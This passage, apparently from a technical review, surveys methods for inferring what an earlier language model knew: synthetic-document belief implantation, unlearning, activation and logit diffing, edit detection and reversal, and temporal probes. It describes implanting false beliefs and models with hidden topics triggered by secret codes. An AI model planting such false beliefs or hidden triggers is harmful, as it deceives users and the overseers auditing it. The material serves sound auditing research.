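Slocum and colleagues also probed the model's activations. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell true statements from false ones across all these subjects. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible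 earlier events. Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than normal web text.

This makes the chancellor question harder to answer. If the original model's data ended in April 2025, later articles about Merz's election would be in the category that is easiest to implant. A truth probe on the later model would probably give about the same reading whether the model had learned of the election in pretraining or from synthetic articles written months afterwards.

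Resistance to argument might give a better clue to where a belief came from. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model deep beliefs without training it separately on each fact. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents with the relevant facts listed in the system prompt, so that it would learn to treat whatever appears there as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but in long arguments the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs from training on 10,000 documents about a single fact. If a later model drops "Merz" after a few turns of unsupported objections, the investigator should check for a hidden prompt. They should also test how easily the model gives up facts it certainly learned in pretraining, because some models can be talked out of those too.

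Training on synthetic documents has side effects; in the truth-probe experiments, it made models more likely to treat made-up people and companies as real. If a later model generates a statement that it has heard of an obscure firm, the statement may therefore reflect this general tendency rather than knowledge inherited from the original model.

### Is forgotten knowledge erased?

Unlearning aims instead to stop a model from producing particular information. A developer might train the model to make certain passages less likely, or to refuse questions about them. Testing the model with obvious questions can show only that it no longer gives the information when asked in those ways.

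Xie and colleagues applied the same analysis to unlearned models that could still produce the supposedly forgotten information. They found that, as in edited models, the behaviour depended on particular attention components and on particular directions within their weights. The training had made the information harder to reach but had not removed it.

The checkpoint experiments on ordinary forgetting also support this, since the models kept traces of many facts that they could no longer state. But models can still lose knowledge. Some of the models in those experiments also lost facts more gradually, and thousands of edits can evidently do serious damage.

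A recently suppressed fact is probably still in the weights, but one that has been through a great deal of later training may not be. An investigator who finds that a later model can't name Merz should therefore check the log-probability of the answer before concluding that the information is gone. If the developer has used unlearning, a refusal reflects the developer's wishes and is very weak evidence of what the original model knew.

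### Comparing a model before and after

An investigator who has both versions of a model can look for what changed without knowing which facts to test. If the earlier version is a base model and the later one is the chatbot that wrote the disputed output, the comparison shows what fine-tuning added to the chatbot. If the earlier version is the chatbot itself, direct questions would be enough to check what changed about the chancellor, but a comparison could reveal changes that nobody thought to ask about.

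Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that text on unrelated subjects can reveal what a model trained on. They ran both versions on the openings of 10,000 random web documents and, for each of the first five token positions, averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

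Patchscope and steering are two simple ways to read δ. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model name related words, and steering adds δ to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers steered a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cats.

They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models. An AI agent that had these readings and could ask each version five questions identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent recovered a good number of the details in only 30% of cases.

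Minder and colleagues raise the main criticisms of this result themselves. Every document in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so a model can predict those documents better by favouring that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. When they removed this constant bias, predictions got worse on the training documents and, for two of three models, better on ordinary web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mixing also weakened the model's belief in the implanted facts. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chatbots left little or no readable trace.

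The recipe in *Believe It or Not* already included an equal amount of web text, and it produced durable beliefs in a much larger model. A model can probably hold an implanted claim firmly and still show no clear trace of it on this test. A commercial chatbot has trained on thousands of subjects at once, so the method is unlikely to reveal a single item such as Merz's election.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recover specific facts using only the two models' output probabilities. At each position they score every candidate token x by

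(1 + β) log p_after(x) − β log p_before(x)

and generate text from these scores. Suppose the earlier version gives "Scholz" a probability of 0.9 and "Merz" 0.02, and the later one gives them 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 1, the scores correspond to weights of p_after² / p_before, which are 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 for "Scholz" and 0.2² / 0.02 = 2 for "Merz". The later model still prefers "Scholz" by three to one, but the combined system prefers "Merz" by five to one. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top probability in the later model are excluded, which keeps the subtraction from favouring nonsense.

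The researchers left out the markers that normally signal a chat and had the models continue from openings that suggest no subject, such as "The" or "It". They tested five sets of invented facts in each of four models. In 16 of the 20 combinations, an AI agent reading 50 generated texts recovered several exact names, numbers or other details. The activation differences mostly revealed only the general subject. These were the same narrowly trained models, so the objection about exaggerated traces also applies.

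The generated texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model's texts and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another's. Claude had invented her while writing the training documents, and her name appeared in 25–56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. An odd detail like this can help show where a model learned something. If a later model associated Merz's election with an expert who doesn't exist, synthetic documents would be a more likely source than newspapers.

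The final approach trains the model to describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any of these versions would describe its change correctly with the adapter attached. They tested this on 100 new versions of Qwen3-4B, each with a hidden favourite topic that it revealed only when given a secret code. The descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, while the models' answers when asked directly scored 1.21. With a second adapter, models summarised invented news stories they had been trained on, and the summaries scored 4.22.

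Neither adapter worked on the other's task, and scores there fell to about 1.2. A third adapter, trained to report the secret codes themselves, got none of 100 right in any of the five models. An investigator would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to expect before training an adapter to describe it. The investigator would also need to check the description by other means, because the adapter has learned to give plausible answers of the expected type and may do so even when the change was of a different kind.

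## Recovering earlier knowledge from a changed model

If the original weights are gone, an investigator has to work backwards from a later model, which requires assuming something about what changed.

### Different originals, same later model

The one-parameter model shows why. Suppose one original has θ = 0, another has θ = 1, and a developer trains both on the same new values of around 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, as before, each step removes a fifth of the difference between them. After 20 steps the difference is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, and after 100 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision numbers near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so the two models will normally end up with the same stored weight, and no one can tell from that weight which original it came from.

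Running the training steps backwards doesn't help, even for someone who has every training example. Each backward step divides any error by 0.8, so over 100 steps an error of one millionth grows to about 5,000. Large networks don't lose everything this way, since later training barely affects some directions in their weights.

Usually the investigator doesn't know what the later training or editing did, either. For any matrix of weights,

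W_later = W_original + Δ

and only the left-hand side is available. A weight of 10 could be 1 plus a change of 9, or 4 plus a change of 6. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, start from this equation and make progress by assuming that Δ is one simple, strong change. That is reasonable for a ROME edit, but not for months of ordinary training.

### Detecting an edit

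The later model might name Merz as chancellor because a developer edited that answer in. In that case, the answer is no evidence that the original model knew of the election, so it is worth checking for an edit first.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a detector that relies on the tendency of edited answers to be unnaturally confident. The researchers used four methods to edit up to 1,000 facts in each of two models. For each fact, they asked a reworded question and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token, along with the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained a classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited, and tested it on others. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that were flagged. On unedited models, F1 was 46–50%.

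| Editing method | F1 across two models and two sets of facts |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MEND | 54–81% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |

MEND and MALMEN use a separately trained network to calculate the weight changes. Edited facts stand out less with these methods because MEND also makes the model more confident about unedited facts, and MALMEN raises confidence only slightly.

The classifier needs examples of known edits. An investigator can make these on a related model, because classifiers trained on an edited base model worked about as well on edits to its instruction-tuned version. However, the investigator has to guess which editing method the developer used. With MALMEN, classifiers could fail even when only the kind of fact changed. Those trained on one collection of facts scored only 26% and 7% on the other.

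False alarms would also be a problem in a search for unknown edits. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J on the harder set of facts, 79% of the flagged facts were real edits, and the classifier caught 77% of the edits. If half the test facts were edited, it must also have flagged about 20% of the unedited facts. In a model with ten edits among 1,000 facts, it would then catch about eight of the edits and wrongly flag about 200 other facts. The classifier is therefore better suited to checking one suspicious answer. The experiments didn't cover fine-tuning, so a negative result for "Merz" wouldn't rule out that the model learned it that way.

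### Removing an edit

Youssef and colleagues use the chancellor question as their own example of an edit, changing the answer from "Olaf Scholz" to "Friedrich Merz". They want to work from the edited weights alone, without the original matrix, the editing prompt or either answer.

To find the new answer that an edit inserted, the researchers made 600 known edits and put each edited matrix into the model in turn. They trained one layer until the model output each matrix's new answer. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens. Given the matrix from a ROME edit it hadn't seen, the trained model produced the right new answer in 91–99% of cases. For AlphaEdit edits, it was right less than 3% of the time, probably because that method makes the new answer less dominant. The 600 training edits also started from the unedited model, which the investigator no longer has.

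Undoing the edit needs no training. The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components, ordered from largest to smallest:

W_later = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a column vector, each v is a column vector transposed into a row, and each σ is the size of that component. A ROME edit is itself a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong to override the other information the layer retrieves about the subject, so it should be among the largest components. The researchers remove the first k components, put the rest back into the model and ask the question again.

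They tested this on 310 ROME edits per model. The table gives the results for the value of k that recovered the most old answers, based on only the next token.

| Model | Components dropped | Old answer returned | New answer remained | Neither (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 4% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 11% |

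The results differ between models because the edit is more concentrated in some than in others. In GPT2-XL, the largest component points in almost the same direction as the edit, and removing it restored 87% of the old answers. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several components, and removing the largest restored only 5%.

Removing an edit is easier than restoring the old answer. Suppose the original matrix doubles the first number of a key and leaves the second unchanged, and the edit makes it multiply the second number by 10. The edited matrix has two components, of sizes 10 and 2. Dropping the larger one removes the edit, but it also removes the original's effect on the second number, so the matrix now multiplies that number by 0 instead of 1. A real matrix has thousands of components, and the others often, but not always, retain enough of the old value to restore the old answer.

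Reversing an edit may produce a plausible but wrong answer instead of the earlier one. Before editing, Llama 3 gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian. An edit changed this to Belgian, and after the reversal the model continued with "the United States". In the chancellor case, the reversed model might well answer "Angela Merkel", and an investigator without the original couldn't tell whether that was the model's earlier answer.

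The investigator also has to choose k without knowing the old answers, whereas Youssef and colleagues chose the best values by comparing results with the original model's outputs. The choice matters a lot for other editing methods. Reversing AlphaEdit recovered at most 81% of the old answers in GPT2-XL, with 475 components dropped, and 64% in Llama 3, with 2,162 dropped. For models with 1,000 MEMIT edits made at once, the best rates were 47–67%. Dropping 15 components did little other harm to Llama 3, whose scores on six language tests stayed about the same.

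### Undoing only the later edits

The model that produced the output may already have been edited. If the developer edited some facts in May 2025 and Merz's chancellorship in July, the model that answered in June contained the May edits, so removing every edit would recover an earlier version than the one that answered.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo chosen edits and keep the rest. They also break the edited matrix into components, but instead of removing the largest ones whole, they multiply each number in those components' u and v by a gate, a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the gates until the model's output on the chosen facts resembles that of a model with all the large components removed, a crude stand-in for the missing original. These editing methods act at the last token of the subject,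 so a penalty discourages changes at other tokens.

The researchers made 100 edits and then reversed 50 of them. The table shows how often the resulting model's next token matched the original model's on the reversed facts, and how often it matched the edited model's on the facts they meant to keep.

| | GPT2-XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, reversed facts | 96% | 84% | 76% |
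| ROME, kept facts | 74% | 90% | 84% |
| MEMIT, reversed facts | 82% | 62% | 59% |
| MEMIT, kept facts | 84% | 70% | 55% |

Before any reversal, 21–47% of the edited models' answers to the test's reworded questions about the target facts already matched the original model's, which accounts for part of this success. MEMIT edits are harder to undo, probably because each one is spread over several layers. Reversing one edit at a time usually worked better than reversing 50 at once.

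The method requires somebody to identify the edits to reverse first, so any mistakes by a detector carry over into the reversal. For the June 2025 answer, the investigator would also need to know which edits were made after June, and only the developer's records are likely to show that.

### Prompts that bring back old answers

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, leave the edited weights alone and look for an input that makes the model give its old answers. Their method, MEMENTO, places 16 trainable lists of numbers before each question, in the positions where the first tokens would normally go. They train this prefix on 1,000 edited facts whose old answers they know. The training has four aims:

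- make the old answer likely;
- make it likelier than the new answer;
- leave the model's predictions on unrelated text unchanged;
- match the predictions of the unedited model.

They then tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's 80% of the time. A second version, which replaces the trainable numbers with ordinary text that anyone can type into a chat window, produced a match 49% of the time.

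The prefix seems to do more than cancel edits, since it also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%. With the prefix, a model may therefore output facts that the original contained but wouldn't have output if asked normally. This makes the prefix more suitable for finding out what the original's weights held than for working out what the original would have output.

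Another reason for caution is that the edits replaced true facts with false ones, so a prefix that merely favoured well-established answers would do well in this test. Corrections in real products replace outdated answers, such as "Scholz", with true ones. A good control would use facts that the original model got wrong and the edits corrected.

Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the MEMIT edits' effect inside the model by 64–87%. The reduction was about as large for the facts the prefix failed to recover, so weakening an edit isn't enough to bring the old answer back. This agrees with the results from dropping components.

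Training the stronger version requires the unedited model, which is gone in the case considered here. The text version can be trained without that model, but it still needs a list of edits and the answers they replaced. A prefix trained on one editing method worked nearly as well on the others, so an investigator might try making some edits to a close relative of the lost model and training a prefix on that model. The main experiments did not move prefixes between different models, so it is unclear how well this would work.

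### Working back from several descendants

One later model gives one equation with two unknowns: the original model's weights and the change made to them. Each additional model descended from the same original gives another equation that includes the original's weights.

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) posed this problem for models fine-tuned with LoRA. Descendant i then has the weights

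W_i = W + B_i A_i

where W is the lost original. B_i A_i is the product of LoRA's two small matrices and has a low rank r, meaning that it changes W along only r directions. The task is to find a single W that leaves a remainder of rank r or less in every descendant, and to get within a chosen distance of the true weights.

A simpler kind of change shows why the number of descendants matters. Suppose an original model has the weights (4, 7, 2), and two developers each change one number, producing (9, 7, 2) and (4, 1, 2). Given only these two descendants, the original could be either (4, 7, 2) or (9, 1, 2), since each is one change away from both. A third descendant, (4, 7, 5), rules out (9, 1, 2) because all three numbers differ. LoRA usually changes nearly every number, but only along a few directions, and similar reasoning applies to those directions.

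One way to search for W starts with the average of the descendants as a first guess. The investigator subtracts this guess from each descendant, finds the matrix of rank r closest to the difference, and subtracts that matrix from that descendant. The average of the results is a better guess, and the investigator repeats these steps until the guess stops changing.

This works only if all the descendants come from the same original, which the lineage test based on training order can help to check. Their developers must have used LoRA, since ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights in any direction. The changes must also differ from one another. If every developer had trained on the same correction about Merz, the shared part of the change would be indistinguishable from part of the original.

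The method also recovers only the common ancestor. If several customers had used LoRA to fine-tune the chatbot that answered "Olaf Scholz", and had kept the full weights, the investigator could hope to recover that chatbot and query it directly. If the ancestor was instead a base model that the developer later trained into the chatbot, the recovered model would lack everything the chatbot learned in that later training.

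### How recently did the model learn it?

If a later model knows of Merz's election, the investigator will want to know whether it learned this before or after the disputed answer. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that a model's activations contain some information about the order in which it learned things.

The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with an invented one, so that the model couldn't rely on its pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. Then they asked the model new questions about the names and averaged its activations for each group. Along one direction in the activations, the six averages lined up in the order of training. Probes could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probes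 hadn't been trained on. With more natural names, accuracy was about 80%, and neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. When the researchers trained the model on all the groups mixed together from the beginning, the probes did no better than chance, as expected.

In a separate experiment with two groups, the researchers fine-tuned the model to say which training stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names left out of that fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had to learn this task from labelled examples, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary chatbot can report when it learned something.

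The probes put the groups in order but don't give calendar dates, and a developer can train a model on pages from 2019 after pages from 2025. A group's position also depends on more than the order of training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the recent end, and some other groups changed places. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it towards the recent end. After another 30 passes over all the groups mixed together, the accuracy of new probes had fallen to 60–63%.

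These effects make the chancellor question especially hard. Newspapers kept writing about Chancellor Merz, so the fact would have appeared many times in a later model's training after June 2025, and it would look recent even if the original model had known it. Merz's name had also been in the training data for years. In another test, two stages included the same people but asked different questions. Probes identified which stage contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this weak signal.

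A better candidate would be a fact that the press soon stopped reporting, such as that Merz needed two ballots. The investigator would also need comparison facts whose place in the training order they already know. But the experiments covered only fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether probes can recover the order in which a model learned facts during pretraining.

### Asking for an answer as of an earlier date

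To recover the original model's answer, an instruction to a later model has to name the point where the original's knowledge ended. Telling the later model to answer as though it were June 2025 would fail in this case, because a well-informed model should then answer "Merz". The work on effective cut-offs found that a model's knowledge seldom ends at a single date.

A model may be unable to ignore what it learned later, even with the right date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on three kinds of questions, each with an instruction that set an earlier knowledge cut-off.

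| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | Who is the US president, with a cut-off in 2022? | 82.5% |
| Words that changed meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cut-off around 2010? | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cut-off in 2018? | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is hard because it doesn't mention the pandemic. A model with a real cut-off in 2018 would answer 2020, the scheduled year, but a current model has to notice that the Games were postponed to 2021 because of an event it should ignore. Correct answers to the factual questions are weak evidence that a model has set aside later knowledge, because it can answer them by knowing history. It can know that Joe Biden was president in 2022 while also knowing who came next.

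Forecasts provide a stricter test, because later knowledge can shift a probability without appearing in the text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. In 201 of the questions, the outcome came before every model's cut-off, and in the other 276 it came after. They scored each forecast with the Brier score

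B = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups of questions. It closed only 48% of the gap. For business questions it closed 91%, but for politics and geopolitics only 33%, perhaps because elections and similar events get so much coverage.

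The later questions may simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's stated cut-off but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. This is fair evidence of a leak, but it rests on only two models and on stated cut-offs, which can be wrong by months.

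Over 98% of the reasoning passages the models wrote under the instruction contained no reference to later events, yet the advantage on the earlier questions remained. An investigator who found no mention of Merz in the reasoning therefore could not be sure that the answer was free of later knowledge.

The two studies had conflicting results for reasoning models. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, they did far better than other models on the questions about consequences, succeeding in roughly half to three quarters of cases. In the forecasting study, they benefited more from later knowledge than the other models did. The difference may come from the tasks. Models in the first study chose between two answers, and a model can reason its way to the one that fits the earlier date. A forecast requires a probability, which reasoning can't determine exactly.

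Better instructions help to some extent. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall worked better than prompts for direct answers or step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on questions about consequences. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, change the model's scores for the next token instead of its instructions. They steer a large model with two small ones, one fine-tuned on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. This is useful for financial forecasting, where researchers know which period they want to exclude. But an investigator who uses it to find out whether the original model knew of Merz's election must first decide whether the election belongs with the information to forget, which makes the test circular.

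### Models trained only on old text

A model may also imitate the style of a period while drawing on later knowledge. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A model trained to estimate publication dates dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples of period prose instead of one didn't help.

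Fine-tuning a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on about 2,000 passages from the period fixed the dates almost completely, but the text was less convincing to people. When expert readers in a second experiment tried to pick out a real passage shown beside three generated ones, they chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's text 30% of the time. An automatic judge of style is therefore a poor test of whether later knowledge is gone. A later model trained on the original's old conversations could pass a similar test and still contain knowledge about Merz.

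Underwood and colleagues also tried GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its prose matched the period well but was less coherent than GPT-4o's. Economists have built modern equivalents to keep future information out of their forecasts. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, trained chat models on text from before a fixed date, including the examples that teach them to follow instructions. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each and yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. Tests of how well each model predicts text from different years confirmed that its knowledge stops at its cut-off.

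Even a collection of old books can contain newer text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". The phrase comes from the scanned copies and is easy to spot, but a modern editor's introduction or a wrongly dated web page would be harder to notice.

A date-limited model can show what a model of its size could learn from text from before a certain date. The last of the *DatedGPT* models could serve as another control for the chancellor question. It can't replace the lost original, which had different training data, many more weights and its own fine-tuning. If the date-limited model fails to answer a question about German politics in 2024, the original may still have known the answer.

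### Imitating an earlier version

A developer who expects questions about old models could include earlier versions' outputs in each new model's training data, each tagged with its version. With enough tagged examples, the new model could respond to a tag by answering as that version might have. The developer could also store, for each old version, a LoRA adapter that makes the new model behave like that version.

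One obvious objection is that the new model would imitate the old one's manner but answer from its own weights, and it could sound just as sure about things the old one never learned. If several tagged examples name Scholz as chancellor, the new model will probably name him too, but the logs already contain that information. If nobody asked the old model how many ballots Merz needed, the new model has no example to follow, and its answer may come from reports in its later training data.

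The developer could make the imitation more faithful by also giving the new model the old model's chain of thought from the conversation in question. The new model would then be interpreting another model's transcript, as the newer Claude models did with the records of the security tests. The developer can at least measure the imitation's accuracy by keeping some of the old model's recorded answers out of training and checking how often the new model reproduces them. Questions the old model got wrong would be the most useful, because a new model answering from its own knowledge would tend to get them right.
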